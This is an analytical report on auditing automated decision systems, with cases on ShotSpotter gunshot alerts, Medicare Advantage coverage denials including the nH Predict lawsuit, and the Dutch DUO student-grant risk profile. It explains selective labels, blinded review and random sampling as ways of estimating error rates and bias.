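A fair comparison would also need the results of searches after ordinary 911 calls about gunfire. If officers find evidence after only 10% of those calls, a 10% rate for ShotSpotter would reflect the difficulty of finding shell casings in the dark more than the accuracy of the microphones.

The police records show some of what happened to people after an alert. Chicago officers reported stopping 1,740 people in connection with 1,056 of the alerts. They patted someone down after 825 of those alerts and recovered a gun after 152. The Inspector General also read 72 other stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter. In ten, officers who were not responding to any particular alert cited the number of alerts in the neighbourhood as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. A false alert can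 therefore affect people long after the officers who responded to it have left. Neither the company's accuracy rate nor the share of alerts with evidence measures this harm.

### What a live-fire test adds

In a controlled live-fire test, a team fires guns at recorded times and places, then checks which shots the system reports and where it locates them. The testers know about every shot, including those nobody would have reported to the police. To measure false alerts, they must also set off fireworks and make other loud noises. The company's reviewers shouldn't know a test is under way.

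Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), of Clarkson University, criticised SoundThinking for not reporting false-positive and false-negative rates under realistic conditions. The company's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects the claim that SoundThinking has never published results from validation testing.

A city can't learn from even a good test what share of its alerts are for gunfire, because that also depends on how many other bangs occur there. Suppose that in testing, a system sends an alert for 95% of gunshots and 5% of firecrackers. In a week with 100 gunshots and 100 firecrackers, it would send 100 alerts, 95 of them for gunfire. In a holiday week with 100 gunshots and 2,000 firecrackers, it would send 195 alerts, just under half of them for gunfire. An auditor would need a live-fire test to count misses and a random sample of alerts from everyday use to estimate how many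 are false.

### Changed labels in court

In 2020 Chicago prosecutors charged Michael Williams, 64, with shooting a 25-year-old man whom he had dropped off at a hospital. ShotSpotter's software had labelled the sound a firework, and a reviewer had changed the label to a gunshot. According to ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client*, Williams's lawyers also said that another employee had later moved the sound's location a mile, to a street where a camera had recorded his car.

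The claim about the location did not hold up. Vice publicised it in *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI*, but later added that the map and coordinates in the original alert already showed the same intersection. After receiving the full alert, the Associated Press published a *Clarification* confirming that the street address had changed between the two reports. SoundThinking's explanation, in IPVM's *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations*, is that the coordinates differed by about 23 metres and fell in a large park with a single street address.

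Nobody disputes that the label changed. SoundThinking says this is how the system should work, since a person makes the final decision on every alert. The company also denies that its alert led to Williams's arrest, which came about three months later. It says its forensic report may have helped free him, because such reports cover outdoor gunfire and the prosecution's theory involved a shot inside a car. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2021.

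Silvon Simmons stood trial in Rochester, New York, accused of shooting at a police officer. A ShotSpotter engineer testified that an employee had reclassified a helicopter sound as gunfire because the police told them to, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by The Independent. Simmons spent 18 months in jail before his trial. The jury acquitted him of three charges and convicted him of a fourth, possessing a weapon, but the judge reversed that conviction in 2018. The Democrat and Chronicle's *Judge tosses conviction of man accused of shooting at cop* (2018) reports that the judge ruled the ShotSpotter evidence was not reliable enough without other evidence to support it.

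Simmons sued the city and several of its employees in March 2017, before his criminal trial. In 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York removed the company and its engineer from the case. According to SoundThinking's *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, a federal appeals court ruled in June 2025 that the audio was properly authenticated and relevant. The two rulings on the audio are compatible, because a recording can be admissible without being enough to convict someone on its own.

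### Access to the company's records

An outsider would need records of many changed labels, not just one, to tell whether reviewers usually improve on the software. The company fought a request for such records in *People v. Jones* (Appellate Court of Illinois, 2023).

Chicago police stopped Merritt Jones's car in November 2021 while responding to an alert for a single shot. They found no gun but arrested him for drunk driving. His lawyers wanted to argue that the stop was illegal because the alert was unreliable, and they sent the company 41 requests for records. It answered 22, handing over the audio and the locations of the sensors involved. It opposed the rest as too broad or irrelevant, arguing that the officers knew nothing about the system's inner workings when they stopped the car.

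The trial judge refused to order the release of the software and narrowed several other requests. But she told the company to produce:

- the training and qualifications of the reviewers who had handled the alert, without their names
- all changes of classification in Chicago in the three months before and after the stop
- the last calibration logs for the sensors involved
- any studies of the system's performance in Chicago, or written confirmation that none existed
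- the procedures that its reviewers followed

The company refused, and the judge fined it $50 for contempt so that it could appeal at once. The appeals court cancelled the fine but upheld her order. It reasoned that when police act on information from someone else, the prosecution has to show that the source was reliable, whatever the officers themselves knew. The court limited the decision to this case, in which the alert appeared to be the only reason for the stop, and said that defendants had no general right to broad disclosure.

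### Three powers over the records

Custody of these records gives the holder three powers: to alter them, to withhold them, and to choose what to keep.

A reviewer who hears a gunshot should correct a label that says "firework", but the auditor needs to see the old label, the new one, who changed it, when and why. SoundThinking says it protects the audio and data from its sensors with *hashing*, which calculates a short code from a file. If the file is changed later, it produces a different code. Hashing can reveal changes to a recording, especially if someone outside the company holds the codes, but it can't show whether a reviewer labelled the recording correctly.

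Withholding records can also protect residents' privacy. In 2019 the Policing Project at New York University reviewed the system's privacy risks at the company's request and found a small chance that the sensors could pick up conversations. It recommended that the company keep sensor locations secret and resist requests and subpoenas for audio. SoundThinking says it has adopted the recommendations, but these protections can also keep auditors from getting the information they need. Even the New York police didn't know exactly where the sensors were, which made it hard for the Comptroller's auditors to check whether sensor placement followed the pattern of shootings.

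The company also chooses what to keep. It told Michigan Public that it automatically deletes raw audio every 30 hours unless the audio has led to a confirmed gunshot. This is good for privacy, but if a reviewer wrongly dismisses a shooting and nobody complains in time, the evidence of the mistake is deleted. The police also choose what to keep in their own records. New York police didn't record later confirmations, and Chicago's records had no result for one alert in six.

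None of the outside auditors could overcome all three powers. The consultants had the company's alert counts, error reports and conclusions, but no police results to check them against. The Chicago Inspector General had the city's results but relied mainly on public records to describe the company's process. The New York auditors had police data and the company's performance reports, and they interviewed its staff. However, they could not see later confirmations that nobody had recorded.

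The company's power to choose which recordings to keep is the hardest to correct for afterward. A court can order a company to release a record, as in Jones's case, and a log of changes can reveal an altered label, but neither can recover deleted audio. The company could instead save a random sample of dismissed sounds, cut to the few seconds around each bang, and give it to an outside auditor. Listeners who didn't know the company's decisions could judge these clips alongside a sample of published alerts. The listeners would also make mistakes, and a firecracker that fools the company's reviewer might fool them, so the auditor should first check their accuracy on recordings from a live-fire test.

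### Contracts in 2026

Cities can ask for such terms when a contract comes up for renewal. New York's police got their 90% target this way in 2021, though the target was flawed. The Comptroller later urged the police to evaluate the system properly before renewing again, but they replied that there wasn't time.

Several cities have been reconsidering their contracts, and Denver is phasing the system out by the end of 2026. CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026) reports that officers there found shell casings after 6,672 of 25,217 alerts since 2020, or 26%. This figure isn't directly comparable to Chicago's 9%, because the two measure different things. Denver's police also don't respond to every alert. Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology* (2026) explains that they go if the system reports at least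 three shots, if someone has also called 911, or if the area is a known hotspot. Police can't find evidence from alerts they don't investigate, even when there was gunfire.

In June, Detroit was comparing bids from SoundThinking and two competitors while its police asked for a nine-month extension. New Bedford, Massachusetts, let its contract expire, but the system was still running in August while the city held new talks with the company (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*). In September, the council in Springfield, Illinois, postponed a vote on a three-year, $1.1 million renewal so the mayor could seek changes to the agreement (Gardner Lara, 2026, *ShotSpotter stalls*).

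SoundThinking (2026) lists renewals by other cities, including a five-year deal with Albuquerque and three-year deals with Worcester, Massachusetts, and Peoria, Illinois. Fayetteville, North Carolina, has extended its coverage through 2029. Researchers at Duke University had evaluated the system there. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*, they could not compare the accuracy of its alerts with that of 911 calls because the data they received did not show whether officers had verified the reported gunshots at the scene.

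## Insurance denials in Medicare Advantage, decided again by outside physicians

None of the gunshot-detection auditors could draw a random sample of alerts and have outside experts judge each one. A US government auditor has done something close to that with health insurers' refusals of treatment and payment.

Medicare is the public health insurance programme for older Americans and some people with disabilities. More than half of its members now get their cover through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each person. The insurer must cover the same services as original Medicare, the government-run version, but each expensive service it refuses can add to its profits. For many services, a doctor or hospital has to get the insurer's approval in advance (*prior authorisation*). The insurer can also refuse to pay for a service the patient has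 already received.

### The Inspector General's sample

The results are in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The office asked 15 of the largest insurers to list every denial they issued in the first week of June 2019. From about 283,000 denials, it drew random samples of 250 prior-authorisation denials and 250 payment denials, then dropped 70 cases that didn't belong in the study, such as duplicate claims. Outside reviewers decided the remaining 430 cases again.

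| | Prior authorisation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Denials of requests that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Projected number that week | 1,631 of 12,273 | 28,949 of 160,378 |
| Main causes | Insurers' own clinical criteria; needless demands for documents | Staff mistakes; wrongly programmed systems |

Medical coding experts, who know the coverage and billing rules, read every file first. They settled 268 cases on administrative grounds, such as whether a claim had missed a deadline. The other 162 also went to a physician in a suitable specialty, who decided whether the patient needed the service. If the physician said no, the denial counted as correct. If the physician said yes, or wanted a second opinion, three physicians discussed the case and had to agree that the service was necessary. A coding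 expert then checked the request against Medicare's rules.

This procedure probably favoured the insurers, since one physician could confirm a denial but it took three to overturn one.

Many of the mistaken refusals came from requirements that original Medicare doesn't have. One insurer refused a hand MRI to a 69-year-old who still had pain and weakness five months after a fall, because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. The physicians pointed out that an X-ray may not show injuries to small bones, muscles and ligaments. Another insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. In other cases the insurer asked for documents it already had.

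Payment denials had more mundane causes. One insurer denied a $108 payment to a physical therapy provider because its system chose the wrong taxpayer number, which made the provider appear to have no contract with the insurer. After the auditors asked for the file, the insurer found the fault and said it might have affected 163 other payment requests. A random sample can therefore reveal a systematic error even when the sampled case involves little money.

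The 13% figure is the share of cases in which an insurer refused a service that original Medicare would probably have covered. Insurers may not have broken the rules in all of these cases. Medicare allows them to use their own clinical criteria if these are no more restrictive than its coverage policies, and HHS OIG could not tell whether the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, would accept a requirement such as an X-ray before a CT scan. CMS agreed to issue clearer guidance.

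*Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (ThinkAdvisor, 2022) describes the response from AHIP, the insurers' trade group. AHIP called the report misleading, noting that insurers had approved 95% of prior-authorisation requests in 2018 and that the auditors had objected to only 33 of 247 denials. If 13% of denials were mistaken, they would make up less than 1% of all requests. AHIP is right to consider mistaken denials as a share of all requests, but insurers denied 1.5 million requests in 2018, and 13% of those would be about 200,000. The auditors did not sample approvals, so the audit cannot show how often insurers paid for care that the rules exclude.

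The audit also did not sort denials by whether an algorithm had influenced them, and its "system errors" include ordinary programming mistakes. The 13% is therefore an error rate for the insurers' whole decision process, including whatever software they used at the time.

### Why appeals cannot give an error rate

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, and patients appeal 100 of them (1%) and win 90. If the appeal decisions are all correct, 90 of the appealed denials were wrong and 10 were right. Nobody has checked the other 9,900, so the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 0.9% (90 in 10,000), if those were all right, to 99.9% (9,990 in 10,000), if they were all wrong. This is the selective labels problem again, but here patients determine which cases get a second look by deciding whether to appeal.

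Now suppose an auditor picks 250 of the 10,000 denials at random and finds that 13% are wrong. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary between samples, is √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 250), or about 2.1 percentage points. Going roughly two standard errors either way gives a range of 9% to 17%, which is about 8 points wide, compared with 99 points without the sample.

The Inspector General's interval is wider, at 9% to 19%, because the sample was not a simple random one. The auditors took only 50 cases from the two insurers with the most prior-authorisation denials, to avoid sending them too many requests for files. Each of those cases represented about 104 denials, while each case from the nine smallest insurers represented about 21. A mistake at one of the two large insurers therefore moved the estimate about five times as much as a mistake at one of the nine smallest.

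The same audit shows that appeals can leave most mistakes undetected. Within three months, insurers had reversed only about 343 of the estimated 1,631 mistaken prior-authorisation denials, or one in five. In the sample, insurers reversed every mistaken denial that someone appealed. Most of the mistaken denials stood because nobody had appealed them.

Newer figures also leave the error rate unclear. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. Out of every 100 denials, insurers overturned about 17 and upheld 1, and nobody appealed the other 82.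 Even if every appeal decision was right, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17% to 99%.

The lower figure is also unreliable, because an insurer may reverse a denial for reasons other than having made a mistake. If it upholds the denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public star rating. The health policy research organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers who expect few appeals might prefer to reverse a denial rather than take that risk. Patients with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, in which case the unchallenged denials would include a smaller share of mistakes than the 95% suggests.

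Appeals are still useful to an auditor. A 95% reversal rate is a good reason to randomly sample the nursing-facility denials that nobody appealed. Inpatient rehabilitation denials, for which KFF gives a 43% reversal rate, need sampling just as much, since the lower rate could mean better first decisions or a tougher approach to appeals.

### The dispute over nH Predict

In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it had used software called nH Predict to deny them coverage (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*). The software estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, and UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it in handling requests for such *post-acute care*. The patients' policy documents had promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". According to *Plaintiffs'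 Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), members would not have paid the same premiums had they known that the software would replace the promised review.

UnitedHealth says the case rests on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. Magistrate judge Shannon Elkins left that question for later in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith.

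Both accounts could be partly true. A medical director might sign every denial while the coordinators who prepare the cases are under pressure to follow the software's estimate. Much of what Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to disclose is relevant to that possibility.

| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth need not disclose |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, who developed it, and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
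| Its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of staff who recommend post-acute care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Savings on post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth | Its overall revenue and profits |

Without the data and code, the patients' experts can't rerun the software's predictions. They could still test the denials, because a physician can decide from the medical record whether a patient needed another week of nursing care.

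UnitedHealth must also name the medical directors and coordinators who decided to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. The company had objected that thousands of employees had worked on such decisions across the class. The order does not specify how to choose the 300. A random sample from the full list could support an estimate for the whole class, unlike a set of convenient cases picked by the company.

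The case is still a long way from trial. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, moved the deadline for the patients' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose changes to the other dates. Georgetown Law's docket lists another scheduling order on 18 September, so the trial date may have moved too.

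### What the denial rates can and cannot support

In October 2024, the Democratic majority staff of a Senate subcommittee published an investigation of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Between 2019 and 2022, all three denied requests for post-acute care at far higher rates than requests for other care, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials* (2024). Axios (2024) reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose each year as the company introduced automated processes. Elkins, citing the investigation, claims that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

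The timing makes nH Predict worth investigating, but naviHealth and its staff arrived along with the software, so timing alone can't separate their effects. A denial rate doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If an insurer goes from refusing 10 requests in 100 to refusing 20, the extra 10 refusals might all be for people who needed the care, or for people who could have managed safely at home.

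Other figures make it even harder to attribute the denials to nH Predict. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation. HHS OIG puts naviHealth's denial rate for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 14%. Yet UnitedHealth's side stated in a declaration, which Elkins accepted, that naviHealth uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities. If so, something else explains naviHealth's highest denial rates. Care in the other two settings is also more expensive, which gives insurers more reason to question it.

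The patients claim that UnitedHealth knows the algorithm has "a 90% error rate", as InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth nursing-facility denials that patients appealed in 2024. That figure doesn't confirm the claimed error rate, because it excludes denials that nobody appealed and measures the final decisions, which may differ from the software's estimates.

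The Inspector General's 13% does not settle the matter in UnitedHealth's favour either, because UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict on 1 July 2019, more than three weeks after the week the auditors sampled.

### What outside physicians can get wrong

Incomplete records can lead a reviewer to the wrong decision. The Inspector General's reviewers worked from records the insurers supplied, and although the auditors asked for missing documents, they could not verify that they had everything. If an insurer leaves out a therapist's note that a patient can't stand unaided, a wrongful refusal of nursing care may look reasonable. An auditor can reduce this risk by also getting a copy of the record from the hospital. Cases that remain too incomplete to judge belong in a separate category, because counting them as correct would reward the insurer for losing documents.

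More complete files can create the opposite problem, *hindsight bias*. Suppose an insurer refuses a nursing-facility stay, and the patient goes home and breaks a hip in a fall a week later. A reviewer who knows about the fall may think the danger was obvious, even if nothing in the file suggested it on the day of the decision. The reviewer should see only what the insurer had, or could have obtained with a reasonable request, when it made the decision.

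Reviewers may also give too much weight to the software's answer. Suppose a physician would have allowed a patient 25 days of nursing care, but first reads the software's prediction of 14 days and settles on 18. An insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would then look almost right, because the prediction influenced both the original decision and the review of it.

The remedy is *blinding*, or hiding information that could sway the reviewer. Someone outside the review team removes the software's output, the insurer's decision and its reasons, and anything that happened afterwards. They must also remove indirect traces of this information, such as a case note that gives the predicted discharge date. The sample should include approvals as well, because reviewers who see only denials know the insurer's decision in every case.

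The 2022 audit was not blind in this sense. Every case was a denial, the auditors requested the insurer's reasons and any record of an appeal, and HHS OIG describes no step to hide these from the physicians. The coding experts had to see the reasons because their job included checking the rules the insurer had cited. A future audit could blind the physicians and still check those rules by having a physician record a verdict on the blinded file before seeing the insurer's explanation. The physician could then change the verdict, but the auditor would keep both versions.

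An auditor can test how much the software's prediction affects physician reviewers by showing it to only half of them, chosen at random. If those who saw the prediction upheld 90% of denials and the others upheld 80% of the same denials, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the prediction was affecting the physicians' decisions.

Even blinded physicians will disagree about what a patient needs. In *double review*, two physicians judge each case separately, and a third settles any disagreements. Suppose they review 250 denials. The first two physicians agree that 25 were wrong and 205 were right, but split on the other 20. The error rate is then 10% if every disputed denial was right and 18% if every one was wrong. That range comes entirely from differences in medical judgement, and sampling error adds further uncertainty. Reviewing 2,500 denials would reduce the sampling error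 to just over one percentage point either way, but it wouldn't make the physicians disagree less often.

These two physicians agree on 92% of the cases, but they would agree on 76% even if each called 14% of denials wrong at random. The auditor should therefore publish how often they agreed that a denial was wrong, as well as the overall agreement rate.

The Inspector General's three-physician calls served a different purpose. Discussion can correct an oversight and probably made the reviewers more consistent, but it can also let one confident physician persuade the other two. Recording each physician's view before the call would have shown how much they disagreed. Neither method prevents errors with a shared cause, such as a crucial document missing from every reviewer's copy of the file.

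### Medicare's own AI reviews

Original Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In 2026 it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in which private companies use AI to help review requests for a limited set of services. Under terms CMS announced in 2025, the companies earn a share of the spending their reviews avert, adjusted for quality measures. Software may approve a request, but a licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse one.

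That clinician works for the company, so the safeguard does not remove the conflict of interest. Suppose a company earns 20% of the savings and refuses 1,000 requests for services that cost $5,000 each. If none of the patients gets the service, Medicare saves $5 million and the company earns $1 million. If 13% of the refusals are wrong, $130,000 of that fee comes from denying people care they were entitled to.

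Doctors can resubmit a refused request, and if they provide the service anyway and Medicare refuses to pay, they can appeal. Both routes can correct individual mistakes, but neither gives an error rate. To estimate one, physicians who have no stake in the savings could review a random sample of each company's refusals for CMS, without seeing the software's recommendation. CMS could then take back the fee for the estimated share of refusals that were wrong.

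## Dutch student-grant checks: disparity measured at each step

The Medicare auditors could estimate how many refusals were wrong, but not how much the software, the insurers' rules and their staff had each contributed to the errors. An audit in the Netherlands measured one disparity at each step of a decision process and found that most of it arose in the steps after the algorithm.

DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs) is the Dutch agency that pays student grants, including one for students who live away from their parents. Some students claim that grant while still living at home. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO used a risk profile to look for them. The profile was a fixed formula with no machine learning, and it scored more than 350,000 students.

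### From a score to a decision

Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, sets out the formula. DUO gave each student points for age and for the distance between the student's postcode and the parents', and sometimes added points for registration history. It then multiplied the total by 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Suppose two students of the same age live equally far from their parents and each have 60 points. The student in basic vocational education scores 72 and the university student scores 48. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, so only the vocational student is high risk.

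A DUO employee then went through a list of students for each region, roughly from the highest score to the lowest, and chose whom to check. The employee left out students in student houses, couples and single parents. DUO instructed employees to look for students who lived near their parents, with a family with small children, or in a home with less than 12 square metres per resident. The list also showed each student's name.

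An outside firm visited the address and reported to DUO, which decided whether the student had misused the grant. DUO could stop a grant or impose a fine without hard evidence, and a few conversations with neighbours were sometimes enough, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Students could file an objection with DUO and then go to court.

### Who knew where students came from

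In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had helped in these cases had a migration background. DUO replied that its algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality, according to a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Studiefinanciering*, 2023). That was true, and DUO had reached the same conclusion a few years earlier when it checked the profile for direct discrimination. DUO does not seem to have examined whether neutral criteria could disadvantage one group.

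The lawyers' figure was not a good measure either, since it covered only accused students who had found a lawyer. To learn more, DUO hired Algorithm Audit, and the education ministry hired the accounting firm PwC. DUO held no data on migration background, which was a problem for both.

PwC used statistics on the residents of each postcode area instead. It concluded that one could not be fully certain that DUO had treated equal cases equally. Algorithm Audit rejected this method because students may differ from their neighbours. If 40% of the people in an area have a migration background and DUO checks ten students there, one cannot assume that four of those students have one. Algorithm Audit's first report therefore left the question open.

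Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, holds data on where residents and their parents were born. DUO sent it the student records, and the office linked them to its own data and returned only totals, such as how many students in a risk category had been born outside Europe. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used the resulting figures on 1,401 groups. Neither DUO nor the auditors learned any individual student's background.

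Under this arrangement DUO, the audited body, could not alter the data on origin, but it still supplied the scores, selections and outcomes. In February 2024, it emerged that DUO's data team had given Algorithm Audit the wrong records for the first report. The records should have covered only January 2014 and January 2019 but also included 2013 and 2018, and Algorithm Audit had to correct a version it had already published. In the addendum, it again warned that it could not guarantee that the data were complete or free of errors.

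### Where the disparity arose

The addendum counts students as having a non-European background if they or at least one of their parents was born outside Europe. The table shows their share at each step. The 2019 figure for all recipients is calculated from the addendum's totals for each risk group.

| Step | Students in 2014 | Non-European background, 2014 | Non-European background, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
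| All recipients of the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | 38.9% |
| High risk according to the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Selected by staff for a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% | 69.1% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| DUO found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% | 75.8% |
| Student objected | 1,290 | 85.2% | 79.3% |
| Objection succeeded | Not stated | Same success rate for all groups | Same success rate for all groups |

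The objections cover the whole calendar year, while the other rows follow students who were receiving the grant on 1 February. This is why there are more objections than findings of misuse in 2014.

In 2014, the profile was 2.0 times as likely to give a high-risk rating to students with a non-European background as to students of Dutch origin. Vocational students and students living near their parents scored higher, and both groups included many students with a non-European background. Age slightly reduced the disparity, because the formula gave younger students more points and students with a non-European background tended to be older.

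Staff selection widened the gap much further. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be listed for a visit. Among students the profile had rated high risk, the ratio was still 5.5.

The addendum's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each step contributed. According to its breakdown by risk group, staff selected 2,400 high-risk students, 640 low-risk students and 140 whose risk was unknown, a total of 3,180. The addendum does not explain why this is more than the 2,810 in the table, though some visits could not take place. If staff had picked these numbers at random within each group, about 32% of the selected students would have had a non-European background, compared with the actual 63%. The profile therefore accounts for about 10 percentage points of the rise from 22% to 63%, and staff selection for about 31.

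This split is approximate because staff worked from the top of the list, and the share with a non-European background was higher among the highest scores. But even if all 2,400 high-risk students had been drawn at random from the very-high category, that share would have been only 38%. The profile might account for somewhat more of the gap in a breakdown by exact score.

An audit of the profile alone would have found a disparity in 2014 but missed a larger one, and in 2019 it might have cleared the system. Students with a non-European background were by then 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be in the high-risk group, but staff selected them 3.6 times as often. The 0.9 figure also combines two groups that scored differently. Children of non-European migrants still tended to get high scores, while many migrants themselves got a score of zero because DUO had no address for their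 parents.

### Why staff selected some students more often

Part of the explanation is probably that staff counted distance from parents a second time. The formula gave extra points to students who lived near their parents, and staff then had instructions to look for those students. In its first report, Algorithm Audit found that students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score in 2014, but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. If DUO had only removed distance from the formula, staff would still have had instructions to look for these students.

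Rules about whom to leave out can have a similar effect, even if nobody is prejudiced. DUO stopped checking student houses after it checked 366 students in Groningen in 2013 and found little misuse. Student houses were also difficult to visit, practically and legally. In a hypothetical group of 100 high-risk students, 36 have a non-European background. If 4 of those 36 and 40 of the other 64 live in student houses, leaving out student houses raises the share with a non-European background from 36% to 57%.

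Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate what caused the disparity in staff selection. Because staff could see names, the figures do not show how much of the disparity came from the instructions and how much from foreign-sounding surnames. DUO could have tested this by hiding the names on a random half of its lists. A smaller disparity on those lists would have suggested that seeing the names contributed to it.

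### Visits, findings and objections

The gap widened again after the visits. The table implies that DUO found misuse in about 60% of the visits to students with a non-European background and 16% of the visits to everyone else. Among all grant recipients, students with a non-European background were at least 20 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to receive a finding of misuse.

Algorithm Audit blames most of this on excessive checking. Suppose two groups of 10,000 students each include 400 who misuse the grant. Inspectors visit 1,000 randomly chosen students from the first group and 100 from the second, and find about 40 cases in the first and about 4 in the second. The first group accounts for about 91% of the cases found, even though misuse is equally common in both groups.

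More visits cannot fully explain the disparity, though, because DUO also found misuse in a larger share of its visits to students with a non-European background. A defender of DUO could argue that the higher rate shows staff had good reasons for choosing these students, because visits made on weak grounds would have found nothing more often.

That argument holds only if DUO's findings were right, and DUO made those findings itself, sometimes relying on what neighbours said. A student who spends most weekends with her parents might convince one inspector, but not another, that she lives away from home. The audit had no data on how inspectors conducted their visits, so it could not show whether the higher rate came from better targeting, more actual misuse or harsher judgements. To find out, outside reviewers could read a random sample of the visit reports with the names removed and decide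 the cases again.

Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found no misuse.

The addendum found no bias in the objection procedure, because objections succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears, since a fair review would have upheld more of one group's objections if DUO had relied on less convincing evidence against that group. Students won one in four court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

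### What a random sample adds

DUO's ordinary checks cannot show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often, because of the selective labels problem. Staff selected about 1 in 18 high-risk students and only 1 in 270 low-risk students, and nobody checked the rest.

A random control sample avoids this problem by giving every student the same chance of a check, whatever the score. DUO and the government's audit service had drawn two such samples to estimate how much misuse remained. They found misuse by 3.6% of 387 students in 2014 and 3.8% of 293 vocational students in 2017. The ordinary checks found it in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019.

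Algorithm Audit's first report therefore calls risk profiling "effective", DUO's term for finding more misuse than a random sample. But the comparison covers the whole selection process, including staff's choices, so it does not show how much the formula helped. The same samples only partly supported the formula. Misuse did not differ significantly by age, and it differed by type of education in 2014 but not in 2017. Some distance categories were consistently linked to misuse. DUO had based its weights on 934 students in 2010 and kept no record of how it chose those students. If staff had picked them by hand, their choices could have carried over into the formula.

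The 2014 sample also gives a rough estimate of how much the checks missed. The ordinary checks found 1,240 cases of misuse. If 3.6% of all recipients misused the grant, there were about 9,000 cases. Because the sample included only 387 students, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4,000 to 14,000.

The samples were too small to compare students by origin. If 22% of the 387 students had a non-European background, that would be about 85 students, and at the average misuse rate only 3 of them would have misused the grant. If the true rates were 6% for students with a non-European background and 3% for everyone else, DUO would have needed to check about 2,600 randomly chosen students to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is almost as many students as it visited in all of 2014.

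Random checks are also inefficient. At these rates, inspectors would need about 28 of them to find one case of misuse, compared with fewer than 3 under the old process. DUO could have used 500 visits a year for a random sample and directed the rest as before, which would have produced a sample of 2,600 in just over five years. The result could still be biased if inspectors treated one group more harshly during visits, because random selection cannot correct for that.

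### Looking for bias without data on origin

Most organisations can't ask a statistics office to link their records. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested a tool that looks for unequal treatment without data on anyone's origin. Some of them worked for Algorithm Audit, which offers the tool. The tool is *unsupervised*, meaning it searches for groups in the data instead of starting with predefined ones.

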